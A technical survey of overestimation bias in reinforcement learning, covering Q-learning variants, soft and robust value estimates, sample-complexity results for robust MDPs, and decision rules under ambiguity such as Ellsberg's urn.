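Suppose that every Q(s′,a′) is right on average. The maximum is still too high on average, because it tends to select whichever action has a lucky error. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The maximum is convex, so

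E( max Q̂(a) ) ≥ max E( Q̂(a) ).

The two sides are equal only if the same action has the highest estimate in every dataset. In 2006 James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse and showed that someone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even when each estimate is unbiased. Their Bayesian remedy was to shrink every estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing them, but a learner facing ambiguity has no such prior.

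In repeated choice, the error accumulates because each inflated value enters the updates of earlier states. Suppose every state offers two equally good actions and taking the maximum adds 0.56σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. The total bias b then satisfies b = γ(b + 0.56σ), which gives 5.1σ when the discount factor γ is 0.9.

Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022), in *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, measured this bias in a three-by-three grid. Each step before the goal gives a random reward of −12 or +10, averaging −1, and reaching the goal gives 5. The correct value of the starting square is about 0.36. Q-learning overestimated it by 14.4.

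A value that is too high does not always lead to a bad choice. Fox and colleagues point out that the loss is greatest when the gap between two actions is about as large as the noise. With independent normal errors of standard deviation σ, picking the action with the higher estimate loses 0.24σ on average if the true gap is σ. The average loss falls to 0.05σ at a gap of 0.1σ, because a mistake hardly matters, and to 0.01σ at a gap of 4σ, because mistakes are rare. Bias that spreads through the updates can still make a clearly inferior action look best if that action leads to a region where the values are badly inflated.

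### Two actions with the same value

The size of the bias is easy to work out for two actions that are both worth 0, when the learner's estimates x and y have independent normal errors with standard deviation σ. The higher estimate equals their average plus half the distance between them:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2.

The average has no bias. Half the distance has a mean of σ/√π, so the maximum has a bias of +0.56σ.

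One correction is to make two independent estimates for each of the two actions, keep the lower one for each, and return the higher of the two kept. If all four estimates are ranked from lowest to highest, the two lowest belong to the same action one time in three. The rule then returns the third lowest, which has a mean of +0.30σ. Otherwise it returns the second lowest, which has a mean of −0.30σ. The bias is therefore −0.10σ.

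The soft value with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy is τ log of the average of exp(Q/τ), or log-mean-exp for short. For two actions it equals

(x + y)/2 + τ log cosh( (x − y)/(2τ) ).

The last term is a smoothed version of half the distance and is always smaller than it. At τ = σ, its mean is 0.21σ. Adding the entropy bonus gives log-sum-exp instead, which is higher by τ log 2, so its bias is 0.90σ at the same τ.

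The table adds two more rules. The double estimator picks an action using one set of estimates and estimates its value with an independent second set. The plain average weights the actions equally, regardless of which looks better. The last column repeats the calculation with true action values of σ and 0, with bias measured relative to σ.

| Estimate of the best value | Bias, equal actions | Variance, equal actions | Mean squared error, equal actions | Bias, one action better by σ |
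|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | +0.56σ | 0.68σ² | 1.00σ² | +0.20σ |
| Maximum of the lower of two | −0.10σ | 0.44σ² | 0.45σ² | −0.44σ |
| Double estimator | 0 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² | −0.24σ |
| Log-mean-exp, τ = σ | +0.21σ | 0.57σ² | 0.61σ² | −0.20σ |
| Log-sum-exp, τ = σ | +0.90σ | 0.57σ² | 1.38σ² | +0.49σ |
| Plain average | 0 | 0.50σ² | 0.50σ² | −0.50σ |

The lower-of-two rule has the smallest mean squared error when the actions are equal, but it uses twice as many estimates as the maximum. If the learner must divide one dataset between the two sets of estimates, each estimate's standard deviation rises to 1.41σ. The rule's bias is then −0.14σ and its variance is 0.88σ², higher than the maximum's. The plain average does well here only because the actions are equal. When one action is better, every rule except the maximum and log-sum-exp underestimates the value.

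### The soft value can err in either direction

The soft value differs from the best action's value even without noise. With true values of 1 and 0 and τ = 1, the best action's value is 1, but log-mean-exp gives 0.62, log-sum-exp gives 1.31, and the soft policy has an expected value of 0.73. Whether soft values are too high or too low therefore depends on which form is used and what it is compared with.

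Noise biases log-mean-exp upward and softening biases it downward, so the two biases can cancel. Fox and colleagues use this to argue that an unbiased temperature always exists. If the current estimates are right on average, updating with the maximum gives too high a value, and updating with the average over the prior policy gives too low a value. Log-mean-exp moves continuously from the maximum to the average as τ rises, so it must be unbiased at some τ in between.

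The argument gives no method for finding that temperature. In the two-action example with a gap of σ, the bias is +0.20σ at temperature zero and −0.20σ at temperature σ, so the required temperature lies between the two. If the actions are equal, the bias is positive at every finite temperature. The right temperature therefore depends on the gap between the actions, which the learner is trying to find out.

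Log-mean-exp reduces the bias in two ways. First, the soft policy puts less weight than the maximum does on an estimate that is high by chance. When the actions are equally good and τ = σ, the soft policy's estimated value is 0.36σ too high on average, compared with 0.56σ for the maximum. Second, the KL penalty subtracts an average of 0.15σ from the soft policy's estimated value.

### The worst case as a penalty on spread

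For small ambiguity sets, the worst case has a simple approximate form. Under a KL penalty with weight λ, the value of an uncertain next state is about

mean − variance/(2λ).

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, use a version of this expansion that holds for any smooth divergence in the same family. The coefficient on the variance depends on the divergence, and the next terms depend on skewness and on how heavy the tails are.

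The formula for a KL ball follows from the link between the two forms. The ball's value is the maximum over λ of the penalised value minus λη. Putting in the approximation gives

max over λ of ( mean − variance/(2λ) − λη ).

The best λ is the standard deviation divided by √(2η), and the result is

mean − √(2η) × standard deviation.

The gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3. For λ = 1, the approximation gives 0.855 and the exact value is 0.841. For η = 0.05, the approximation gives 0.805 and the exact value is 0.793. The exact values are lower mainly because the gamble is skewed, with a small chance of a large loss.

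With two possible next states, the 95% radius is 3.84/(2n), so the deduction in the ball formula is 1.96 × standard deviation/√n. The worst case is therefore the lower end of an ordinary 95% confidence interval around the estimate. The deduction shrinks as n grows, unlike the penalty with a fixed λ.

Subtracting 1.96 standard errors from each estimate greatly overcorrects for the optimizer's curse in a choice between two actions. If both actions are worth 0 and each estimate has standard error σ, the subtraction changes the bias of the maximum from +0.56σ to −1.40σ. The variance and the choice stay the same because both estimates drop by the same amount.

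The choice changes when one estimate is more reliable than the other. Suppose the learner knows that action A is worth 0 and estimates the value of B with error σ. The table shows how often the learner picks B.

| True value of B | Highest estimate | Highest estimate after subtracting 1.96 standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| −σ | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 50% | 2.5% |
| +σ | 84% | 17% |

The worst-case rule almost never chooses a poor action whose estimate happens to be too high, but it passes over a better action 83% of the time. Log-mean-exp does not use the standard errors, so no fixed temperature lets it distinguish between A and B as the worst-case rule does.

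The deduction does not reduce the variance of a value estimate across datasets. For the gamble, each rise of 0.01 in the observed success rate raises the worst-case value over the ball by about 0.014, because it raises the mean and also lowers the estimated spread. With the radius held fixed, the variance of the worst-case estimate is therefore nearly twice that of the nominal one.

### What a little robustness costs

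Gotoh and colleagues found that robustness does reduce a different variance, that of the reward the chosen decision earns on new data. They studied decisions that vary continuously, such as how much to invest in each asset, with rewards that are concave in the decision. The parameter δ measures the amount of robustness and equals 1/λ for a KL penalty. For small δ, the reduction in variance is proportional to δ, and the change in expected reward is almost an order of magnitude smaller.

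In a simple example, an investor chooses an amount x and earns xY − x²/2, where Y is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The expected reward is x − x²/2 and the variance is x². Without robustness, the investor chooses x = 1. With a KL penalty, the best choice is x = 1/(1 + δ). At δ = 0.05, the expected reward is 0.2% lower and the variance 9% lower. At δ = 0.1, the figures are 0.8% and 17%. Doubling δ roughly doubles the reduction in variance but nearly quadruples the loss in expected reward. This is because the expected reward has zero slope at x = 1, so a small decrease in x barely lowers it, while the variance has a positive slope there and falls roughly in proportion to the decrease.

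Gotoh and colleagues tested this on real data by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the existing data. In a portfolio problem with ten assets and only 50 months of returns, every level of robustness lowered the expected utility, but δ = 3 lowered it by just 0.07% and cut the variance by 42%. In a logistic regression on breast cancer data from 569 patients, δ = 0.2 improved the expected log-likelihood by 1.1% and cut its variance by 33%. They attribute such improvements in the mean to another effect of Jensen's inequality, which disappears as the dataset grows.

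These results affect how a designer should set δ. In the portfolio problem, choosing the value with the best average on held-out data would give no robustness, while choosing a conventional confidence level of 90% or more gave very conservative portfolios. Gotoh and colleagues recommend plotting the mean against the variance for a range of δ and choosing from the curve. Their theory covers only small δ. In their experiments, each further increase in δ reduced variance by less and lowered expected reward by more.

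In *Achieving First-Order Statistical Improvements in Data-Driven Optimization*, Lam and Wang (2026) compare many corrections, including worst-case methods and regularisation, with optimising directly on the observed data. They measure excess cost, which is how much worse a decision performs than the best possible one. They prove that, without correct extra information about the problem, any improvement in average excess cost becomes negligible relative to the excess cost itself as the sample grows. Tuning the size of the ambiguity set does not change this.

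Extra information can be as simple as the shape of the noise. For ordinary least-squares regression, a worst-case method with a chi-squared ambiguity set can give a lasting improvement if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal, but not if they are normal. For regression that minimises absolute errors, the reverse is true. In both cases, the improvement appears when the regression method does not match the noise. The designer has to keep the correction large as data accumulate to get this improvement, whereas most published advice is to shrink it.

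Lam and Wang's theorem concerns single decisions made from independent observations, so it does not directly cover a learner that uses its own estimates in later updates. It does show that a learner can remove bias from a value estimate without improving its decision. For example, subtracting the same amount from every action's estimated value can reduce bias, but it doesn't change which action has the highest estimate.

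### Double, clipped and Maxmin Q-learning

Several variants of Q-learning correct the overestimation directly. One is Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt introduced in 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and trains them on different transitions. To update Q₁, it selects the action with the highest Q₁ value in the next state, but uses that action's Q₂ value in the target. A chance overestimate in Q₁ then no longer inflates the target. The method tends to underestimate values instead, because the action with the highest Q₁ value is sometimes inferior. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's grid, its estimate was 7.2 too low.

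SAC uses the lower of two critics' values, a method called clipped double Q-learning. Unlike Double Q-learning, it trains both critics on the same transitions and towards the same target. For an action fixed in advance, the lower of two independent estimates has a bias of −0.56σ. The critics' shared training makes their errors correlated, so the reduction is smaller. The policy also favours actions with high estimates, which raises the values again. Designers who train several reward models from human judgements sometimes take the lowest score to counter the same upward bias.

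Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *Maxmin Q-learning*, extend the idea to N sets of estimates. The target takes the lowest estimate for each action and then the highest of these over the actions:

r + γ max over a′ of min over i of Qᵢ(s′,a′).

With N = 1, this is ordinary Q-learning. Their theorem gives the bias when all M actions have the same true value and the errors are independent and spread evenly between −w and w. Before discounting, it is w(1 − 2t), where

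t = M! / ( (1 + 1/N)(2 + 1/N)…(M + 1/N) ).

As N increases, the bias falls from w(M − 1)/(M + 1) towards −w, so a designer can choose N to bring the bias close to zero.

More estimates also mean less data for each. If one dataset is split equally among N estimates, w grows in proportion to √N. The table applies the formulas to a state with eight actions, where w is the error range of a single estimate that uses all the data.

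| Number of estimates | Bias, a full dataset for each | Bias, one dataset divided | Variance of an action's lowest estimate, one dataset divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.78w | +0.78w | 1.00 |
| 2 | +0.40w | +0.57w | 1.33 |
| 4 | −0.06w | −0.12w | 1.28 |
| 8 | −0.44w | −1.24w | 0.95 |

The last column gives the variance relative to that of the single estimate. Lan and colleagues show that the variance is lower than the single estimate's only when N is at least eight. With eight actions, using four estimates is nearly unbiased but has 28% more variance, and the choice with less variance has a larger bias than ordinary Q-learning. By the same formulas, one value of N can give both zero bias and lower variance only with about 160 actions or more. In practice, the algorithm draws overlapping random samples from one store of transitions, so the errors are neither independent nor as large as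 this calculation assumes.

Maxmin Q-learning resembles a worst-case method, and *Suppressing Overestimation in Q-Learning through Adversarial Behaviors* (Lee and Lee, 2023) makes the connection exact. It adds a dummy opponent who picks which of the N estimates to use, aiming to minimize the return, but cannot change the task's rewards or transitions. In Maxmin Q-learning, the opponent moves after seeing the learner's action, which tends to make the values too low. If the opponent moves first, the learner takes the lowest of the N maxima. In the two-action example, this reversal changes the bias from −0.10σ to +0.10σ.

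The set in this game contains the learner's own noisy estimates, whereas the ambiguity sets of robust MDPs contain models that are plausible given the evidence. The lowest of a few estimates guarantees nothing about the true return, since all of them can be too high if they come from the same unrepresentative data.

### A task in which overestimation helps

Lan and colleagues built a small MDP to show that removing overestimation can slow learning. The learner starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where each of eight actions ends the episode with a reward of μ plus noise drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. Going left is therefore correct if μ is positive and wrong if it is negative. The learner acts at random 10% of the time and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

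With eight noisy actions, Q-learning overestimated the value of state B and kept going left. When μ was positive, this led it to the best policy faster than any other method. Double Q-learning underestimated the value of B so much that it settled on a worse policy. Maxmin Q-learning made progress towards the best policy with two, four, six and eight estimates. When μ was negative, all the methods found the best policy. Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by Maxmin Q-learning with many estimates. The results are averages over 5,000 runs.

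Overestimation here works as a crude form of exploration. It draws the learner to states with noisy rewards, where it gathers more data and the error shrinks. Underestimation does not correct itself this way, because a learner that avoids a state collects no evidence that its estimate was wrong. The extra visits are worthwhile only if the noisy parts of the task are also the good ones.

Noisy rewards can still make ordinary Q-learning fail. In Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must build up speed to climb a hill, Lan and colleagues added random noise to the reward of −1 per step. The methods performed similarly when the noise was small. When its standard deviation was 50, Q-learning failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps, while Maxmin Q-learning was much more stable. In seven video games and control tasks with neural networks, Maxmin Q-learning did as well as or better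 than the alternatives. However, Lan and colleagues picked the best number of estimates for each game, and ordinary Q-learning has no such setting to tune.

### Tests of soft updates and robust averaging

Fox and colleagues' soft method, G-learning, updates with log-mean-exp and lowers the temperature as data accumulate. They tested it on an 8-by-8 grid, where each step has a cost and the learner sometimes slides to a neighbouring square. In one version, every step cost exactly 1. In another, the cost was normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. In a third, each action had its own average cost between 1 and 3, with a standard deviation of 4. They averaged the results over 100 runs of 250,000 updates.

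In both versions with noisy costs, G-learning did better than Q-learning, Double Q-learning and three other methods on all three measures: the bias of the values, their average absolute error, and the extra cost of following the learned policy. Surprisingly, a method that always averages over random actions, and never takes a maximum, beat Q-learning early on before falling behind. This fits the two-action table, where the plain average has a lower variance than the maximum but the largest downward bias once one action is better.

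Fox and colleagues used five preliminary runs in each task to choose G-learning's cooling rate, which gave it a tuning advantage. They drew states and actions at random, so these tests compare the updates and not how well each method gathers data.

In a separate test, the learner had to walk along a cliff and was penalized 5 for falling off. It explored by acting at random 10% of the time. Q-learning quickly found the short path along the edge and kept falling. G-learning stayed further away early in learning, because a policy near the edge has to rule out the downward move, and the KL penalty discourages such certainty. It therefore incurred a lower total penalty while learning, and its values converged faster.

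A worst-case correction can be just as simple. Schmitt-Förster and Sutter (2024), in *Regularized Q-learning through Robust Averaging*, average N sets of estimates and then take the worst case over a ball of radius √ρ around the average. When the estimates are stored in a table, the target becomes

r + γ( max over a′ of the average Q(s′,a′) − √ρ ).

If the ball contains the expected value of the estimates, the result is too low by at most √ρ before discounting. Because the deduction is the same for every state and action, a permanent deduction in a task that never ends would lower all values equally and leave the best policy unchanged. Any effect on behaviour has to come from the averaging, from the way the deduction shrinks during training, or from differences in how often the learner has updated each state.

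Schmitt-Förster and Sutter prove that the estimates converge to the correct values if ρ shrinks to zero. They also show that, with a suitably larger learning rate, the long-run mean squared error is the same as for ordinary Q-learning. The benefit must therefore come early in learning, while data are scarce, which is consistent with Lam and Wang's theorem for single decisions. In randomly generated MDPs with ten states and three actions, robust averaging learned faster at first, and it helped most where Double Q-learning also did well.

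They also counted how many training episodes each method needed to solve two control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The learner used a neural network in LunarLander.

| Method | CartPole, average of 1,000 runs | LunarLander, average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Robust averaging | 386 | 767 |
| Double Q-learning | 402 | 791 |
| Q-learning | 457 | 785 |
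| Maxmin Q-learning | 645 | 770 |

Robust averaging had a modest lead over Double Q-learning in CartPole. The LunarLander results do not show which method is better, because individual runs had standard deviations of 250 episodes or more. Maxmin Q-learning did well in Lan and colleagues' tests, but with eight sets of estimates it was the slowest method in CartPole.

Ordinary settings, such as the learning rate, can matter as much as the choice of method. In Wagenbach and Sabatelli's grid, Q-learning with a low, constant learning rate of 0.05 overestimated by 0.1, compared with 14.4 under the usual decaying rate. Averaging each reward over time before using it led to an underestimate of 1.4. Both changes reduce the noise that the maximum would otherwise turn into bias. The results, which Wagenbach and Sabatelli call preliminary, suggest that comparing a new correction with poorly tuned Q-learning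 can exaggerate the correction's benefit.

### Less bias and better play in deep networks

In CartPole with a neural network, Wagenbach and Sabatelli found that Q-learning overestimated the starting value by 1,459 on average, when the correct value was about 181. Double Q-learning underestimated it by 132. The two methods still balanced the pole about equally well. Even a large error can leave the ranking of the actions unchanged if it raises all the estimates by similar amounts.

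Until recently, most deep-learning versions of Double Q-learning only partly separated the two sets of estimates. The most common version, Double DQN, trains one network and uses an older copy of it as the second set, so the two sets share many errors. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) instead train two sets of estimates, each of which evaluates the actions that the other selects. Both sets use the same network except for its final layer.

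The comparison covered 57 Atari games with five runs per game. Overestimation is the predicted return minus the return the learner achieved. Double DQN overestimated in every game but one. The new method overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games and scored higher in 47, and its combined score, measured relative to human players, was 31% higher. It also made half as many network updates. Giving Double DQN the same lower update rate did not improve its scores, so the update rate alone does not explain the result.

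Reducing bias further did not improve performance further. When Nagarajan and colleagues used two separate networks, the values were often too low, and the improvement over Double DQN shrank to 23%. When they also gave each network its own store of past transitions, overestimation fell again, but performance on a set of 11 games became much worse. Separate networks and data make the errors more independent, as the theory of the double estimator requires, but they also leave each network with less to learn from. In these games, having less to learn from hurt performance more than the remaining bias had.

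## What more data does to each estimate

More data makes a learner's estimates less noisy, but whether the learner should become less cautious depends on why it is cautious. More samples solve the problem if it has seen too few from a world that will stay the same, but not if it will act in a world that may differ from the one it sampled. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that needs a treatment policy but has only another hospital's records, where additional records would only describe the other hospital more precisely.

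### How fast the set and the temperature should shrink

An ambiguity set that represents sampling error should shrink as data accumulate. The radius of a 95% KL ball falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so the deduction from the value falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. If the set instead represents a possible change in the world, its radius should stay the same as n grows. The table shows both cases for the gamble that pays 1 with a nominal probability of 0.9, assuming the observed success rate stays at 0.9.

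| Observations | Worst case, 95% ball | Worst case, fixed radius of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 380 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 3,800 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

By the time it has 380 observations, the learner with the shrinking ball prefers the gamble to a safe action worth 0.82. This choice is correct if the gamble's success rate stays the same. If the gamble succeeds only 80% of the time where the learner will act, the safe action is better, but the learner cannot tell this from the old data. The fixed ball includes the model with the 80% success rate, which has a divergence of 0.044 from the nominal model.

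When the radius is fixed, more data make the estimated worst-case value more precise without making it less cautious. Yang and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the worst-case value around the true nominal model, with an approximately normal error that shrinks as 1/√n. The learner can therefore put a confidence interval around its estimate.

A learner can also handle the two problems separately. *Sample Complexity of Offline Distributionally Robust Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Wang, Shi and Chi, 2024) does this for learning from stored data. The method takes the worst case over a ball of fixed radius, then subtracts a penalty that is larger where the data are thin. As data accumulate, the penalty disappears but the radius stays the same. The designer has to choose the radius using information from outside the sample, such as how much hospitals have differed in the past.

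The temperature τ has no equally direct formula, but a rough calculation suggests a schedule. A soft policy that chooses between two actions with known values loses at most 0.28τ per choice, whatever the gap between the values. If τ falls in proportion to 1/√n, this maximum loss shrinks at the same rate as the sampling error. Fox and colleagues' schedule lowers τ faster, with 1/τ growing in proportion to the number of learning steps, so late in learning their update is close to an ordinary maximum.

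Keeping the temperature τ above zero makes sense if the rewards may change after training, because the entropy term protects against a set of altered rewards whose size depends on τ. It is a poor substitute for a fixed radius if the transitions may change, because no fixed entropy bonus equals a worst case over transitions.

### How many samples a worst-case policy needs

Researchers usually compare methods by sample complexity, the number of samples that guarantee a given accuracy. They assume a simulator that draws next states from the nominal model for any state and action. With S states, A actions in each, discount factor γ and rewards between 0 and 1, finding a policy whose ordinary value is within ε of the best takes about

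SA / ( (1−γ)³ε² )

samples in total. This and the other rates below leave out constant factors and logarithms. Halving ε takes four times as many samples. Moving γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which extends the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) from 10 steps to 100, takes a thousand times as many.

For a worst-case policy, ε is the gap in worst-case value. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the number of samples depends heavily on how one measures the distance between models. They first used total variation, which is the share of probability that one has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the opponent may move up to η for each state and action, the requirement is

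SA / ( (1−γ)² max{1−γ, η} ε² ).

They prove that this many samples suffice and that no method can work with fewer. The worst-case policy never needs more samples than the ordinary one, and with γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1 it needs a tenth as many.

The saving arises because a stronger opponent makes the states' worst-case values more alike. From any state, the opponent can send the learner to the worst state with probability η. If D is the largest difference between the worst-case values of two states, then D is at most 1 + γ(1−η)D. With γ = 0.99 and η = 0.1, D cannot exceed 9.2, whereas ordinary values can differ by up to 100. An error of a given size is therefore larger relative to the differences between states. If the allowed error were instead 1% of the largest possible difference, the same formulas would require about twelve times as much data for the worst-case policy as for the ordinary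 one.

Shi and colleagues got a different result for the χ² divergence, Σ q(s′)(1 − p(s′)/q(s′))², where q is the nominal distribution and p is the opponent's. When η is about 1, learning the worst-case policy takes 1/(1−γ) times as many samples as learning the ordinary one, which is 100 times as many when γ = 0.99.

For example, suppose a bad next state has a probability of 1%, and each set is just large enough for the opponent to raise it to 11%. If the learner overestimates the nominal probability as 1.1%, the worst-case probability becomes 11.1% under total variation, 11.4% under KL and 11.6% under χ². Total variation leaves the error of 0.1 percentage points unchanged, while KL multiplies it by about four and χ² by about six.

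For KL balls, the required sample size also depends on p, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives the smallest sample size yet proved sufficient, and lower bounds for every radius. The table gives each bound as a multiple of the ordinary requirement, SA/((1−γ)³ε²).

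| Distance | Radius η | Enough samples | No method needs fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0 to 1 | (1−γ)/max{1−γ, η} | the same |
| χ² | below 1−γ | (1+η)/(1−γ) | 1 |
| χ² | 1−γ to 1/(1−γ) | (1+η)/(1−γ) | η/((1−γ)(1+η)⁴) |
| χ² | above 1/(1−γ) | (1+η)/(1−γ) | η(1−γ)³ |
| KL | below 1−γ | min{exp(2η/p), 1 + 2√η/p, 2/p} + √η/(1−γ) | 1 |
| KL | 1−γ to 1 | min{exp(2η/p), 1 + 2√η/p, 2/p} + √η/(1−γ) | max{1, η·exp(η)/(1−γ), η²(1−γ)/p} |
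| KL | 1 to log(1/p) | 1/p + exp(η)/(1−γ) | max{1, η·exp(η)/(1−γ), η²(1−γ)/p} |

The KL estimate needs as many samples as the ordinary one when the radius η is below both (1−γ)² and p. With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, a radius of 0.05 raises the number of samples known to be sufficient by a factor of about 5, but the lower bound is consistent with no increase being necessary. At a radius of 0.5, the number required is between 8 and 22 times the ordinary one. These figures ignore constants, so they only show how the requirement grows.

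Once η reaches log(1/p), or 2.3 in this example, the required number of samples drops to about SA/p and no longer depends on ε. The opponent can then make the worst possible next state certain, so the learner needs only enough samples to find out which next states can occur.

The bounds are less settled for s-rectangular sets. Yang and colleagues' sufficient sample sizes are larger for these than for sa-rectangular sets, by a factor of A under total variation and KL and A² under χ². They attribute the increase to the best policy being random, which leaves more policies to compare. They have no lower bound to show that the extra samples are necessary.

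Chen, Wang and Si (2025) prove in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that about SAt²/ε² samples suffice for a learner that maximises its long-run average reward, where t is roughly the number of steps before the starting state stops affecting the process. The ordinary problem needs SAt/ε². Their result requires the ambiguity set to have a small radius, because a larger set can include models in which the learner gets stuck in one part of the environment.

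### Faster learning with an entropy term

A soft value can need far fewer samples. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, considers a KL penalty with temperature τ towards a reference policy. To find a policy whose soft value is within ε of the best, the learner needs about

SA / ( (1−γ)³ ε max{ε, τ} ) + SA/(1−γ)

samples. Liu proves that no method can improve on the first term, provided ε is below about 1/(1−γ) and 1/((1−γ)²τ). When ε is smaller than τ, halving ε takes only twice as many samples, compared with four times as many for an ordinary or worst-case policy.

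The faster rate comes from the curvature of the penalty. A policy's loss in soft value equals τ times the discounted sum of its KL divergences from the best soft policy, over the states it visits. Close to the best policy, this divergence is proportional to the squared error in the estimated action values. For two equally good actions at τ = 1, an error of 0.1 in the gap between them adds 0.00125 to the loss per visit, and an error of 0.05 adds about 0.0003. Since the squared error falls as 1/n, so does the loss. In Liu's simulations on a small problem with a 40-step horizon, the loss fell as 1/√n at first and then as 1/n.

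However, the learner is converging on the best soft policy, which may have a low ordinary value. With a uniform reference policy, the best soft value can be lower than the best ordinary value by up to τ log A/(1−γ). For two actions, γ = 0.9 and τ = 1, that is 6.9 out of a maximum return of 10. To guarantee an ordinary value within ε of the best, the learner has to lower τ to about ε(1−γ)/log A. This makes τ smaller than ε, and the amount of data needed returns to SA/((1−γ)³ε²). The entropy term therefore doesn't reduce the data needed to find a policy with the highest return. *KL-Entropy-Regularized RL with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2022) had already shown that a method with KL and entropy terms can nearly match the ordinary rate.

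When the temperature τ is very high, no data is needed to find a near-optimal policy, because the reference policy's soft value is already within 1/(8τ(1−γ)³) of the best. That bound is 0.125 when γ = 0.9 and τ = 1,000. The penalty for departing from the reference policy is so large that learning from data can improve the soft value only slightly.

The fast rate also holds for Q-learning from stored data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) gives one version that lowers the values of poorly covered actions and one that does not. Even the version without this pessimism reaches the 1/ε rate.

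### Updating a set of beliefs

A learner with a set of beliefs can end up abandoning its own plan if it follows the obvious update rule, which is to update every belief by Bayes' rule and then take the worst case over the results.

In Ellsberg's urn, 30 balls are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The worst-case rule ranks a bet on "black or yellow" above a bet on "red or yellow", because the first has a 2/3 chance of winning and the second may have only 1/3. Now suppose someone draws a ball and announces that it is not yellow. The chance that it is red is now between 1/3 and 1, and the chance that it is black is between 0 and 2/3, so the rule ranks "red or yellow" higher. The person knows before the draw that they will want to switch bets if the ball isn't yellow, and that they will be indifferent if it is, because both bets then win. Economists call this dynamic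 inconsistency.

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed a remedy in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003). They require the set of beliefs to be rectangular, meaning that any belief it contains about the announcement can be combined with any belief it contains about what follows. The same property lets a robust MDP split the worst case into separate updates. In the urn, the chance of yellow can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the chance of red given "not yellow" anything from 1/3 to 1. Combining these freely produces a larger set, in which the lowest chance of "black or yellow" is 0 and that of "red or yellow" is still 1/3. The person now prefers "red or yellow" from the start and never switches.

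The larger set achieves this consistency, but it includes a belief that the chance of red is 1/9, although the person knows that a third of the balls are red. Using it also reverses the choice that Ellsberg's example was meant to explain. And the set depends on the order in which information will arrive, so a different announcement would require a different set.

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that such problems discredit the whole approach. Someone who foresees the switch might pay not to hear the announcement, because hearing it lowers the guaranteed chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3. They found this aversion to free information absurd. They suggested that people make Ellsberg's choices by mistake, applying a suspicion that is sensible when another person may have rigged the bet.

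In a reply, Marciano Siniscalchi argued that these results follow from a trade-off. A person cannot make Ellsberg's choices, always stick to plans, and also ignore outcomes that are no longer possible. Refusing information can then be a reasonable way to protect a good plan. Others, including Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff, have the person stick to the plan and let the updated beliefs depend on it.

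The objection is weaker for a program than for a person, because a designer can fix the program's whole policy in advance. The program would then keep "black or yellow" after the announcement, which guarantees 2/3. But such a policy is harder to compute, because finding it means giving up the separate updates that rectangularity allows.

### Data of unknown quality

Even when the world doesn't change, the learner may not know how informative its data are. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) study a person who tries to learn from n signals which of two equally likely states is true. Each signal points to the true state with the same unknown probability, between 0.5 and 1. A person using the worst-case rule would ignore the signals, however many there were, because they might be pure noise.

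Che and colleagues use minimax regret instead. They define regret as the squared difference between the person's belief and the belief of someone who knows how accurate the signals are. After one signal, the best rule assigns a probability of 0.75 to the state the signal points to. Someone who knew the signal's accuracy would assign 0.5 if it were useless and 1 if it were perfect, so the regret is 1/16 in both cases.

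With more signals, the worst case is a mixture of useless signals and slightly informative ones. For large n, the useless signals have a weight of 0.52, and the others have an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.8/√n. With 10,000 signals, this accuracy is 0.508, so about 5,080 signals point to the true state, 80 more than half. The standard deviation from chance alone is 50, so the person cannot tell whether the surplus is due to chance. The largest expected regret therefore does not fall to zero as n goes to infinity.

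The worst-case accuracy gets closer to 0.5 as n increases, so each sample size has its own worst case. If the true accuracy is instead fixed at any level above 0.5, the person eventually learns the state, though slowly. The error shrinks as exp(−C√n) for some constant C, whereas the error of someone who knew the accuracy would shrink at least as fast as exp(−C′n). To cut the error from one in a thousand to one in a million, the informed person needs roughly twice as many signals and the cautious person roughly four times as many.

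The result depends on fixing the rule before seeing the data. If the worst accuracy could depend on the signals received, the sample size would not affect the largest regret. The model covers beliefs about one fact, not the returns of a policy, but it shows that minimax regret can use data that the worst-case rule would discard.

### A radius that follows the learner's uncertainty

In *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty*, Ganguly and Křetínský (2026) propose an ambiguity set that shrinks as the learner becomes more certain which type of environment it is in. The learner has a list of possible types and a probability for each. Its nominal model is the average over types, and the set's radius is a constant β times the entropy of these probabilities. The radius is therefore largest when all types are equally likely and zero when the learner is certain of the type.

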